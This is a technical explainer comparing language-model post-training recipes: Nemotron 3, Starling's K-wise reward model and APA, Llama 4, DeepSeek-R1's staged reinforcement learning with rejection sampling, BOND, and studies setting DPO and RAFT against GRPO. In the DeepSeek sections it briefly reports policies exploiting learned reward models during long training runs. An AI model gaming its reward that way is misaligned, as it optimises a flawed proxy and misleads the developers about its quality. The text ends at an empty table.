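With Nemotron 3, NVIDIA stopped training each skill separately. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a single reinforcement learning run that covers math, science, code, instructions, search, conversation and tool use. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) explains that training on one kind of task often caused losses on others that the model never recovered, while training on the full mixture steadily improved all benchmarks. In Nemotron-4's SFT, by contrast, NVIDIA had separated skills because mixing them caused conflicts.

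The main stages for Nemotron 3 Nano were SFT, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, reinforcement learning on human preferences, and then verifiable rewards again. NVIDIA still relied on selection to build the SFT data. For formal mathematics, for example, another model attempted each theorem up to four times, with up to eight rounds of correction. A proof checker confirmed 920,000 of the results, and NVIDIA kept 300,000 after further filtering. The SFT data also taught the model to do best-of-$n$ selection itself, by picking the best of several solutions.

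A separate series of NVIDIA models kept training in sequence. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) use GRPO throughout a series of reinforcement learning stages, taking one gradient step on each batch before sampling the next. The policy being trained is therefore always the one that wrote the answers, so PPO's ratio $\rho_t$ equals 1 and clipping has no effect. NVIDIA also removed the KL penalty, which leaves REINFORCE with GRPO's normalized rewards. It chose strictly on-policy training for stability and accuracy, and reports that it also helps keep the answers varied. For human preferences, Nemotron-Cascade used an ordinary reward model, while Nemotron-Cascade 2 used a generative one, a language model that writes out its judgment.

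The recipe for the larger Nemotron 3 models departs from the single mixture. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) puts software engineering in its own stage because an agent takes much longer to work through a programming task than to answer a question, and the rest of the batch would have to wait for it. The stage is separate because of computing time, not because of conflict between skills. Training on human preferences comes last, to improve instruction following and general conversation quality.

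*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which describes NVIDIA's most capable model at the time of its June release, adds a stage of multi-teacher on-policy distillation after SFT and reinforcement learning. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes an answer and a teacher model assigns probabilities to the possible tokens at each point. The student learns from its own samples, as in reinforcement learning, but gets guidance on every token instead of one score at the end.

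*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (October 2026) describes a smaller model for personal computers, trained in the reverse order of Nemotron 3 Super. Training begins with human preferences, using a generative reward model from Nemotron 3 Ultra that also penalizes long reasoning, and then moves to tool use and software engineering with GRPO. Training in a simulated tool environment raised the model's score from 48 to about 56 on 500 public tasks from MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use. With more training, the model completed more of each task, but its official score, which counts only results above a threshold, did not improve.

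## The case for online reinforcement learning: Starling and the recipes of 2025 and 2026

By 2025 NVIDIA recommended online reinforcement learning to any developer with a strong reward model or a program that checks answers. A group at the University of California, Berkeley had already chosen it in November 2023 for Starling-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The group trained its own reward model and published it along with the training data. In the model card, *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues compare Starling with six other open models, four of which were trained with DPO.

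Open projects had a practical reason to prefer DPO. *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training* (2023) found PPO very sensitive to the quality of its reward model. PPO degenerated when the reward model was trained on a small, possibly noisy set of pairs. In one example, that reward model preferred a broken response to a coherent one. DPO worked on the same pairs without special tuning. Starling's reward model was trained on far more data.

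### Nectar's rankings of seven answers

The Berkeley group built a dataset called Nectar. According to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*, Nectar has 183,000 chat prompts, each with seven answers from models that include GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 ranked the answers, and the group had to work around its tendency to score the answers in the first two positions highest. Seven answers form 21 pairs, so Nectar contains about 3.8 million comparisons, well over twice as many as Meta collected from people for Llama 2. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) counts Nectar among the first large datasets to go beyond simple pairs. RLHFlow later used it for its offline DPO run.

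The reward model started from Llama-2-7B-Chat. InstructGPT's developers had also collected rankings, but they split each one into pairs and used the Bradley-Terry loss. The Starling group used a *K-wise* loss, which treats a ranking as a single observation. It rests on the Plackett-Luce model, in which a judge picks the best of all $K$ answers, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For answers numbered from best to worst, the probability of the whole ranking is

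$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}},$$

and the loss is its negative logarithm. With two answers this is the Bradley-Terry formula. For the four answers about autumn leaves, the judge picks A first with a probability of 50%, then B from the remaining three with 74%, then C over D with 79%. Multiplied together, these give the order A, B, C, D a probability of 29%, compared with 4% if the judge ranked at random. The loss is 1.23.

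Splitting a ranking into pairs counts some evidence more than once. If a judge puts A above B and B above C, it follows that A is above C, but the pairwise loss treats that comparison as an independent judgment. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that the pairwise and K-wise losses both recover the true reward with enough data, and that the K-wise loss has the smaller error when the dataset is large. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that judges follow the Plackett-Luce model, which GPT-4 may not do.

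The same paper constructs cases in which a policy that always picks the highest-scoring answer stays well below the best possible reward, however many comparisons the developer collects. This happens when the comparisons provide little information about some answers, whose scores may then be far too high by chance. Lowering the scores of poorly covered answers solves the problem in theory, and the paper suggests regularizing the policy during training as a practical way to do this.

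### The APA update

The Starling group trained the policy with advantage-induced policy alignment (APA) instead of PPO. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues introduced APA in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) because PPO needed many samples, had too many settings, and sometimes caused the model's performance to drop suddenly during training.

APA starts from the usual KL-penalized problem, applied to one token at a time with the advantage $\hat A_t$ in place of the reward. The exact solution multiplies the token's reference probability by $e^{\hat A_t/\lambda}$ and then rescales, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the KL penalty. APA skips the rescaling and trains the policy to match this target with a squared error:

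$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APA}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} - \frac{\hat A_t}{\lambda}\right)^2\right].$$

In the example about leaves, the critic's forecast of 0.6 gave answer A an advantage of +1.2 and D an advantage of −1.7. For a token to which the reference policy gives a probability of 10%, the target with $\lambda = 1$ is 33% in A and 1.8% in D. If the policy overshoots the target, this loss moves it back, whereas PPO's loss has no such target. The squared version of NVIDIA's RPO loss, published two years later, has almost the same form as this loss, but it works on whole answers and uses the average of the other answers instead of a critic.

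Skipping the rescaling is safe only when $\hat A_t/\lambda$ is small. The APA experiments used $\lambda = 0.1$, at which the target for a token with an advantage of 1.2 would be more than 160,000 times its previous probability. The team notes that the learning rate was small and the squared error fell very slowly, so the policy changed little at each step. When the policy changes this little, the loss mostly determines the direction of the update.

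The team trained LLaMA-7B on StackExchange questions with APA and PPO, using settings chosen to give both methods a similar KL divergence. APA reached a higher reward, and GPT-4 preferred the APA model's answers. On HH-RLHF, the team ran each method three times on models with 125 million, 1 billion and 6 billion parameters. APA reached the highest reward at every size, while PPO deteriorated partway through training, especially in the smaller models.

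These experiments leave some doubt that PPO is weaker than APA. The team used the default PPO settings of a public software package, and on HH-RLHF it trained only the last two layers of each model. In a further test, PPO without its KL penalty learned as quickly as APA, though it moved further from the starting policy for the same reward. Part of PPO's trouble therefore came from how it applied the penalty. APA still needs a separate critic, so it saves no memory, and its performance dropped sharply on a fixed dataset. The team compared APA with other reinforcement learning methods but not with DPO or fine-tuning on the best answers.

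### What reinforcement learning added to OpenChat

Starling began as OpenChat-3.5, a strong open model built on Mistral-7B. The table shows its scores before and after APA, along with the scores of other open models from the same model card.

| Model | Preference training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | – | 7.81 | 88.51 | 64.3 |
| Starling-7B | APA | 8.09 | 91.99 | 63.9 |
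| Zephyr-7B-β | DPO | 7.34 | 90.60 | 61.4 |
| Neural-Chat-7B | DPO | 6.84 | 84.53 | 62.4 |
| Tülu 2, 7B | DPO | 6.29 | 85.1 | – |
| Tülu 2, 70B | DPO | 7.89 | 95.1 | – |
| Llama 2-Chat, 70B | PPO | 6.86 | 92.66 | 63 |

Starling scored higher on MT-Bench than every other model tested except GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. But OpenChat had already beaten the 7B DPO models on MT-Bench before any reinforcement learning, so the table is little evidence of how APA compares with DPO. Neither of Starling's model cards reports running DPO or best-of-$n$ on the same data.

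GPT-4 both ranked the training answers and judged MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, so the gains show that reinforcement learning moved the model toward GPT-4's preferences, which people may not share. In *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*, the reward model's card, the group warns that the scores probably favor longer responses and certain formats. AlpacaEval did not yet correct for length. In a passage that The Decoder quotes, the developers wrote that RLHF "primarily enhances the style of the responses". Knowledge, math and coding stayed the same or fell slightly. The developers also thought the results hinted at what online methods could do with large amounts of preference data, and they proposed adding high-quality human responses.

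For the next version, the same researchers worked with the company Nexusflow and switched from APA back to PPO, as Zhu, Frick and colleagues report in *Starling-LM-7B-beta*. They started from a newer OpenChat model and used a 34-billion-parameter reward model, and MT-Bench rose from 8.09 to 8.12. The model card doesn't explain why they returned to PPO. The starting model, the reward model and the algorithm all changed at once, so the small gain can't show which algorithm was better.

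The reward models had more lasting influence. *Starling-RM-34B*, also by the Starling researchers, compares the two on three kinds of preference.

| Reward model | Human preference | Truthfulness | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-7B-alpha | 76.2% | 68.4% | 76.7% | 73.8% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 80.7% | 71.2% | 78.2% | 76.7% |

On the first leaderboard for reward models, published in Ai2's *RewardBench*, the larger Starling reward model came first and the 7B one fourth. Tülu 2 70B and Mixtral, both trained with DPO, took second and third place. A DPO policy can also serve as a reward model, since its log-probability ratio to the reference policy works as a score. The 7B reward model, trained on rankings, thus came close to a DPO model ten times its size, though it is unclear how much of this was due to the K-wise loss and how much to the quality of the Nectar dataset.

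### Llama 4 and the cost of too much fine-tuning

In 2025 developers began to justify online reinforcement learning by its effect on reasoning rather than style. Meta had replaced PPO with DPO in Llama 3, but for Llama 4 it used a short SFT stage, then online reinforcement learning, then a short DPO stage. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) explains that SFT and DPO can constrain a model too much and restrict its exploration during reinforcement learning, which lowers accuracy in reasoning, coding and math.

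Online training can reinforce a good solution only after the policy has produced one. If a model solves a hard problem 5% of the time, sixteen samples have a 56% chance of including at least one correct solution. If heavy fine-tuning on one style of answer lowers the success rate to 0.1%, that chance falls to 1.6%, so the model almost never has a correct solution to learn from.

Meta used Llama models to tag easy examples and removed them, which cut more than half of the SFT data. For Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters, it removed 95%. It also chose hard prompts for the reinforcement learning stage and kept filtering them as the model improved. For Behemoth, it dropped prompts with zero advantage, which under a method such as GRPO are those whose answers are all right or all wrong. If a model solves a prompt 95% of the time, all 16 answers in a batch of 16 will be correct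 in 44% of batches, and the computing time spent on those batches is wasted.

DPO came last, for what Meta calls corner cases of response quality. In that position it can't restrict exploration, because no exploration follows.

Meta avoided reinforcement learning for Llama 3 partly because it was hard to scale. For Behemoth, the company built new software that ran the different models asynchronously on separate processors, and it reports roughly ten times the training efficiency of earlier generations.

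Meta gives no scores with and without the lighter SFT, and doesn't say whether programs or reward models supplied the rewards. It calls the gain from harder prompts a "step change" but doesn't quantify it. Its claims about Llama 4 also need more caution than most. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the benchmark results "were fudged a little bit". Meta had reported scores from models tuned for particular benchmarks and released different models. It did not release Behemoth in the year that followed.

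Other developers' evidence is mixed. NVIDIA had also found that more SFT could harm later reinforcement learning, but in Ai2's experiments with Olmo 3, a DPO stage before reinforcement learning improved the final average score. Both findings could be true if a moderate amount of preference training helps and a large amount narrows the model, but nobody has published a test that varies the amount.

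### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reinforcement learning without SFT

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used reinforcement learning to train a model called R1-Zero directly from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no SFT. They suspected that human-written reasoning would limit what the model could discover, since people often leave out the steps where they check and reconsider their work.

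R1-Zero was trained using GRPO, with 16 answers sampled for each of 32 questions per step. Over 10,400 steps it trained on about 5.3 million answers, roughly 26 times as many as Llama 2's longest PPO runs. The KL coefficient was only 0.001, and the team replaced the reference policy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty did not limit how far the model could move from its starting point over the whole run.

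A program supplied the whole reward. It compared final math answers with known solutions, ran code against test cases, and checked that the reasoning was between the required tags. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and one of 16 answers to a question is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others −0.26. If eight are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1. GRPO therefore reinforces a rare correct answer to a hard question much more strongly than one of many correct answers to an easier question.

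DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of this stage because the team had seen policies exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would have required more compute and complicated the pipeline. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began writing much longer solutions in which it checked its work and tried alternatives, though nobody had shown it examples of this.

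R1-Zero was still a poor assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek used rejection sampling to fix these faults in the released model, R1.

### Rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning

R1's training had four stages:

1. **Cold start.** The team sampled several solutions per prompt from R1-Zero at a temperature of 1.0, kept the correct and readable ones, and used DeepSeek-V3 and human annotators to rewrite them in a more natural style. It then fine-tuned on this data.
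2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** The team used GRPO again, with an added reward for the share of words in the right language.
3. **Rejection sampling and SFT.** The team sampled from the stage 2 model, filtered the answers, added general data and fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples.
4. **Reinforcement learning on everything.** Programs scored reasoning, and learned reward models scored general requests.

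*DeepSeek-R1* puts the cold-start data at thousands of examples, while Lambert gives a figure of more than 100,000.

In stage 2, the team set GRPO's clip range $\epsilon$ to 10, whereas PPO typically uses 0.2. The clip then affected tokens in good answers only after they had become 11 times as likely, and it never affected tokens in bad answers. The team found that a low value cut off learning from too many tokens and that a high one could make training unstable.

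Stage 3 supplied the following data.

| Domain | Examples | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |

About 600,000 of these were reasoning examples. For each prompt, the team sampled several answers and kept every correct one, much as Olmo 3's developers later did. It then removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. The other 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions, translation and software engineering, and many came from DeepSeek-V3's SFT data.

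Selection was useful here for two reasons. First, it could impose requirements that the reinforcement learning reward left out. In the team's ablation, the language reward in stage 2 slightly lowered performance, but a filter can discard an unreadable solution and keep an equally correct, readable one. Second, selection covered more kinds of questions. Stage 2 used only questions that a rule could check, while for stage 3 the team added questions whose answers DeepSeek-V3 judged against a reference solution. A judging error put a bad example in the dataset, but the policy had no chance to learn to exploit the judge over thousands of steps.

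The scores after each stage show what that stage contributed. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, and Aider-Polyglot tests code editing in several programming languages.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
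| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Stage 1 is the most striking result for rejection sampling. Fine-tuning on a fairly small set of selected and rewritten solutions raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%. However, those solutions came from R1-Zero, which had already learned to find them through reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on selected answers transferred much of that skill with little compute, as it had from Llama 2's largest model to its smaller ones.

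Stage 3 raised the Aider-Polyglot score by 19 points and the IFEval and AlpacaEval 2 scores by about six each. DeepSeek credits the general and software engineering data for the gains on Aider-Polyglot and AlpacaEval 2, and most of that data did not come from rejection sampling. The selected reasoning examples seem mainly to have preserved the skills from stage 2 while the model learned other things. Some scores fell, including one on a Chinese knowledge test that went from 91.9 to 86.4 before recovering in stage 4. DeepSeek reports no run that went straight from stage 2 to stage 4, so whether stage 3 is needed remains untested.

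R1-Zero still beat the finished R1 by 4.3 points on GPQA-Diamond and 9.3 on CNMO. This fits the claim that supervised training narrows what reinforcement learning can find. But R1-Zero also had a higher limit on answer length late in training, 65,536 tokens against 32,768 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage, and its accuracy jumped when the team raised that limit. The longer limit may explain as much of the gap as supervised training does.

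### Learned rewards for the last 400 steps

DeepSeek used learned reward models only briefly. Stage 4 lasted 1,700 steps, and only the last 400 included general prompts and preference rewards. More steps with these rewards led to reward exploitation.

To train the helpfulness reward model, the team had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of answers four times, with the order assigned at random, and kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. The team also matched the lengths of chosen and rejected answers across the dataset so that the model would not learn to prefer long ones. This model scored only the final response. A separate safety model, trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe, scored both the reasoning and the final response.

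Stage 4 raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 25.5 points and the Arena-Hard score by 16.7. No other benchmark in the table rose nearly as much except Codeforces, which uses a different scale. A learned reward can evidently change how a model converses a great deal in a few hundred steps. Some of the Arena-Hard gain may be specific to that benchmark, because DeepSeek-V3 had judged the training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format.

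Starling had relied on a learned reward model throughout, while R1-Zero used only rewards computed by programs. R1 used both in sequence, with much less time on the learned rewards. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and Ai2's Olmo 3 divided the work in roughly the same way, with program-checked tasks making up most of the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek says it limited training on learned rewards because a model that assigns rewards becomes easier to exploit as training continues. For tasks such as writing, the company therefore used supervised data and only hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning. It regards large-scale reinforcement learning on such tasks as an unsolved problem.

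### Rejection sampling in newer recipes

Lambert writes that two of Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed R1's recipe. That recipe uses fine-tuning on selected answers to prepare the model for reinforcement learning and later to combine the results with general data, but no longer as a substitute for reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek also proposed rejection sampling for software engineering, where checking an answer is slow. R1 improved little on DeepSeek-V3 in this area because running a project's tests takes so long that the company did little large-scale reinforcement learning on such tasks. With rejection sampling, the developer can finish all the tests before training begins, so processors don't sit idle between updates. DeepSeek suggested asynchronous checking during reinforcement learning as an alternative. NVIDIA faced the same delays with Nemotron 3 Super and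 gave software engineering its own reinforcement learning stage.

Google DeepMind's BOND makes best-of-$n$ the target of an online algorithm. Sessa and colleagues train the policy so that a single answer from it follows the same distribution as the best of $n$ answers from an earlier model. To measure the remaining distance they use the Jeffreys divergence, a weighted sum of the KL divergence in both directions:

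$$J = (1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{best-of-}n} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + w\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{best-of-}n}).$$

The forward term, on the left, is large when the policy rarely writes answers that best-of-$n$ would return, and minimizing it amounts to ordinary SFT on the winners. The backward term uses the policy's own samples and is large when the policy writes answers that best-of-$n$ would almost never return.

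The model in the earlier example writes A, B, C and D with equal probability, and best-of-4 returns them 68%, 25%, 6% and 0.4% of the time. Before training, the forward term is 0.59 and the backward term is 1.15, because the policy writes the false answer D a quarter of the time. A policy that wrote only A would lower the backward term to 0.38, but its forward term would be infinite because it would never write B. The backward term therefore penalizes bad answers, and the forward term keeps the policy from writing only one good answer.

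Sampling a large $n$ at every step would take a lot of compute, so BOND applies best-of-$n$ with only a few answers to a moving anchor, a reference model it updates as the policy improves. Repeating this selection approaches the effect of selecting from many answers. On Google's Gemma models, BOND outperformed other RLHF algorithms on several benchmarks.

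## Whether rejected answers teach something the best answer does not

BOND, like DPO, PPO and GRPO, makes poor answers less likely. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards them after they have been generated and scored, which wastes any information they hold that the best answer lacks. But some teams have matched or nearly matched reinforcement learning while training only on good answers.

### What the rejected answer adds to the gradient

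Training moves the network's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For SFT on the best answer $y^+$, that direction is

$$-\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x).$$

For DPO it is

$$-\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-a)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big],$$

where $a$ is again the gap between the two answers that the policy implies. The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-a)$ starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks as the policy learns to separate the pair, while SFT keeps pushing at full weight. The subtracted term pushes the rejected answer down.

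Suppose the model can write only answers A to D about autumn leaves, each with probability 25%, and has one adjustable score for each. Leaving out DPO's factor, one step of size 1 in each direction gives these probabilities:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on A | 47.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| DPO, A over D | 53.4% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 7.2% |

SFT takes the same amount from each of the other answers, while DPO takes most of the probability from D.

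A real network has no separate score for each answer, so a change that raises one answer also affects similar ones. Write $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small DPO step of size $s$ changes them by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^+) = s\,\big(\|g^+\|^2 - g^+ \!\cdot g^-\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^-) = s\,\big(g^+ \!\cdot g^- - \|g^-\|^2\big).$$

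The product $g^+ \cdot g^-$ is large when the two answers are similar. If $\|g^+\|^2 = 1$, $\|g^-\|^2 = 2.25$ and $g^+ \cdot g^- = 1.2$, a DPO step lowers the chosen answer's log-probability by $0.2s$ and the rejected answer's by $1.05s$. The loss falls even though the chosen answer has become less likely, which is the weakness of DPO described earlier. An SFT step on the chosen answer would raise the two log-probabilities by $s$ and $1.2s$ respectively.

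Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, observed both effects. On AlpacaFarm data, DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and rejected answers in a 1.4-billion-parameter model. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, it raised the probability of the chosen answer and lowered that of the rejected one. The team attributes this second result to the larger model and the clearer contrast within pairs, such as a GPT-4 answer paired with one from GPT-3.5. SFT on the chosen answers raised the probability of both answers in both models.

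Similarity between different pairs also matters. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took one DPO step on a single pair. The chosen answer and a third answer close to it in meaning became more likely, while the rejected answer became less likely. After a step on the whole dataset, many chosen answers became less likely. The researchers attribute this partly to training on one answer changing the probability of related answers.

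*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes another imbalance, caused by the logarithms in the DPO loss. If the chosen answer has a probability of 40% and the rejected one 10%, taking one percentage point from the rejected answer widens the gap between their log-probabilities about four times as much as adding one to the chosen answer. Training can therefore lower the loss mainly by making the rejected answer less likely, and the probability it loses may go to answers outside the dataset.

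Adding an SFT term on the chosen answer, as Llama 3 and Nemotron-4 both did, counteracts this, but the term's weight is hard to set. Cho and colleagues calculate that with $\beta = 0.1$ and a weight of 1, the SFT term pushes the chosen answer's probability up at least ten times as hard as DPO does. DPO pushes the rejected answer down only as hard as it pushes the chosen answer up, so training is close to SFT on the best answer.

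### When pushing answers down helps

Tajwar and colleagues expected the usefulness of this downward push, which they call a *negative gradient*, to depend on how often the starting model already writes the best answers. Raising the probability of those answers may be enough if the model writes them often, but training has to move probability much further if it rarely does.

They began with an artificial task in which the policy wrote sequences of ten tokens and the reward was known exactly. One reward favored sequences that the starting policy rarely wrote, and another favored common ones. They fine-tuned on best-of-$n$ answers from a fixed dataset, with and without a term that lowered the probability of the rejected answers. Adding the term clearly improved the result under both rewards. The ablation is unusually clean, though the task is much simpler than language.

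The team then trained language models with rewards based on length. When the reward favored very short answers, which the starting model seldom wrote, DPO shortened the model's answers much more than SFT on the preferred answers did, but the two methods performed about equally well when the reward favored answers of average length. On AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback, which are closer to ordinary chat, DPO again raised the score from the ground-truth reward model more than SFT did.

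In these comparisons, SFT used only the preferred answer of each pair. Llama 3 selected far more strictly, keeping the best of 10 to 30 samples, so the results probably understate what rejection sampling can do. The tests with fresh samples partly address this limitation. On the length tasks with rare targets, DPO on pairs from the current policy did better than both offline DPO and supervised training on fresh samples, so the rejected answers were still useful when the samples came from the improving model.

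### RAFT against GRPO on mathematics

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), a team that included three of RAFT's developers, reached a different conclusion in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They trained two models on problems from a set of about 860,000 with known answers. In each iteration they took 1,024 problems and sampled four solutions to each for RAFT and GRPO. A program scored correct solutions +1 and wrong ones −1.

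RAFT fine-tuned the model on only the correct solutions. RAFT++ added PPO's probability ratio and clip but still used only correct solutions. REINFORCE made correct solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely. The team tuned every method's settings. The table gives average accuracy on three math tests, with 16 attempts at each problem.

| Method | Solutions used | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
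|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | Correct | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | Correct | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | Pairs | 48.8 | – |
| PPO | All | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| REINFORCE | All | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | All, if rewards differ | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ scored 0.2 and 0.8 points lower than GRPO. Adding the ratio and clip to RAFT had raised its scores by 3.8 and 1.7 points, so they mattered more than the wrong solutions did. With the Llama model, REINFORCE scored lower than RAFT, which ignored the wrong solutions.

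To find out why GRPO beat REINFORCE, the team changed one part of REINFORCE at a time on the Llama model. GRPO doesn't update on a group whose four solutions are all wrong, because every advantage is then zero, but REINFORCE makes all four less likely. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, 41% of its groups of four will be entirely wrong. Dropping the entirely wrong groups gave the largest improvement. Dropping the entirely correct groups helped little, as did dividing rewards by their standard deviation. A version of REINFORCE that dropped both kinds of group averaged 56.4 on Qwen and 28.5 on Llama, level with GRPO.

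Rejection sampling avoids this problem because a group with no correct solution gives it nothing to train on. The ablation suggests that a wrong solution is more useful when the same group also contains a correct one. Otherwise, training moves probability away from the wrong solutions without directing it toward a correct one.

The wrong solutions did help late in training. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Over the same period, RAFT++'s *entropy*, a measure of how varied the model's token choices are, fell much faster than GRPO's. A policy with low entropy tries fewer kinds of solution, so it finds fewer new correct ones. When Xiong and colleagues raised the upper clip limit from 0.2 to 0.28 on the Llama model, entropy stayed higher and RAFT++ improved in the later stages. Wrong solutions may therefore help partly by preserving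 variety, which a developer can also do in other ways.

### Training on wrong answers alone

In another 2025 experiment, Xinyu Zhu and colleagues tested rewarding correct solutions and penalizing wrong ones separately. According to Chaudhry's (2026) summary in *Is it RL or Data?*, reinforcing only correct solutions raised accuracy on a single attempt but lowered the chance of success over many attempts, while penalizing only wrong solutions often matched GRPO.

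*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) explains how a model can improve without training on a correct answer. Pretraining has already given the model a distribution over answers, and when training makes the wrong ones less likely, their probability moves to the plausible answers that remain. This depends on the starting model giving good answers reasonable probability. In the toy model, lowering only D's probability raises A, B and C equally, so it removes the false answer but doesn't favor the full explanation in A over the vague one in C.

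The kind of wrong answer also seems to matter. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding that a model learns considerably more from near misses than from random wrong answers, and trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. Xiong and colleagues suspect that labeling a whole solution by its final answer is too coarse, since most of its steps may be sound.

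### A larger gap in 2026

Chaudhry's own experiment found a much bigger advantage for GRPO. It used Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model, and counting problems such as filtering a range of integers and giving the median of what remains. For rejection sampling, he drew 192 solutions per problem from the starting model and fine-tuned on all the correct ones. GRPO instead sampled from the current policy over 300 steps. He tuned rejection sampling over 27 runs but used one fixed recipe for GRPO.

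The table shows accuracy on 300 test problems, averaged over three runs. The starting model scored 67.3%. The "curated" set keeps the problems that the starting model solved in one to seven of eight attempts.

| Training problems | Rejection sampling | GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
| 100 mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| 73 curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |

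The curated set did not help rejection sampling, which suggests that GRPO's advantage did not come mainly from ignoring uninformative problems. But the curation also removed 20 hard problems. The starting model had solved at least 15 of these in its 192 attempts, so removing them discarded some rare correct solutions.

These results don't contradict those of Xiong and colleagues, because their RAFT sampled from the current policy in every iteration. Chaudhry tested an intermediate version with three rounds of sampling, which scored 70.1% on the curated problems and closed about 30% of the gap. The other 70% combines the effects of wrong solutions, more frequent sampling, a higher learning rate and more samples. The mix of problems also differed, since only 595 of the 7,961 correct solutions from the mixed set came from hard problems, while GRPO sampled each problem equally often and made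 most of its gains on hard ones.

GRPO mainly made the model more reliable. With 64 attempts per problem, the starting model already solved 98.0% of 100 test problems, and the GRPO models solved between 95.7% and 96.7%. Both methods had access to correct solutions, but GRPO made the model produce them more often.

### Chosen and rejected answers in DPO

Other studies vary the answers in DPO's pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* starts from Tülu 3's 8B SFT model and uses a reward model to sort five answers to each prompt by quality. On UltraFeedback prompts, pairing the best answer with the worst raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 36.5. Pairing the best with the second-best gave 33.6, while pairing the second-worst with the worst gave only 25.8, so the quality of the chosen answer mattered far more than that of the rejected one. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) had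 already argued that DPO is more sensitive to chosen answers, and its method drops pairs with poor chosen answers during training.

This is compatible with the finding by Cho and colleagues that rejected answers dominate the loss, because a rejected answer can strongly affect the update without its exact quality making much difference to the final model.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* also compares DPO with SFT on the same chosen answers. The rejected answers for DPO came from the current policy.

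| Prompts | SFT on chosen answers | DPO |
|---|---|---|
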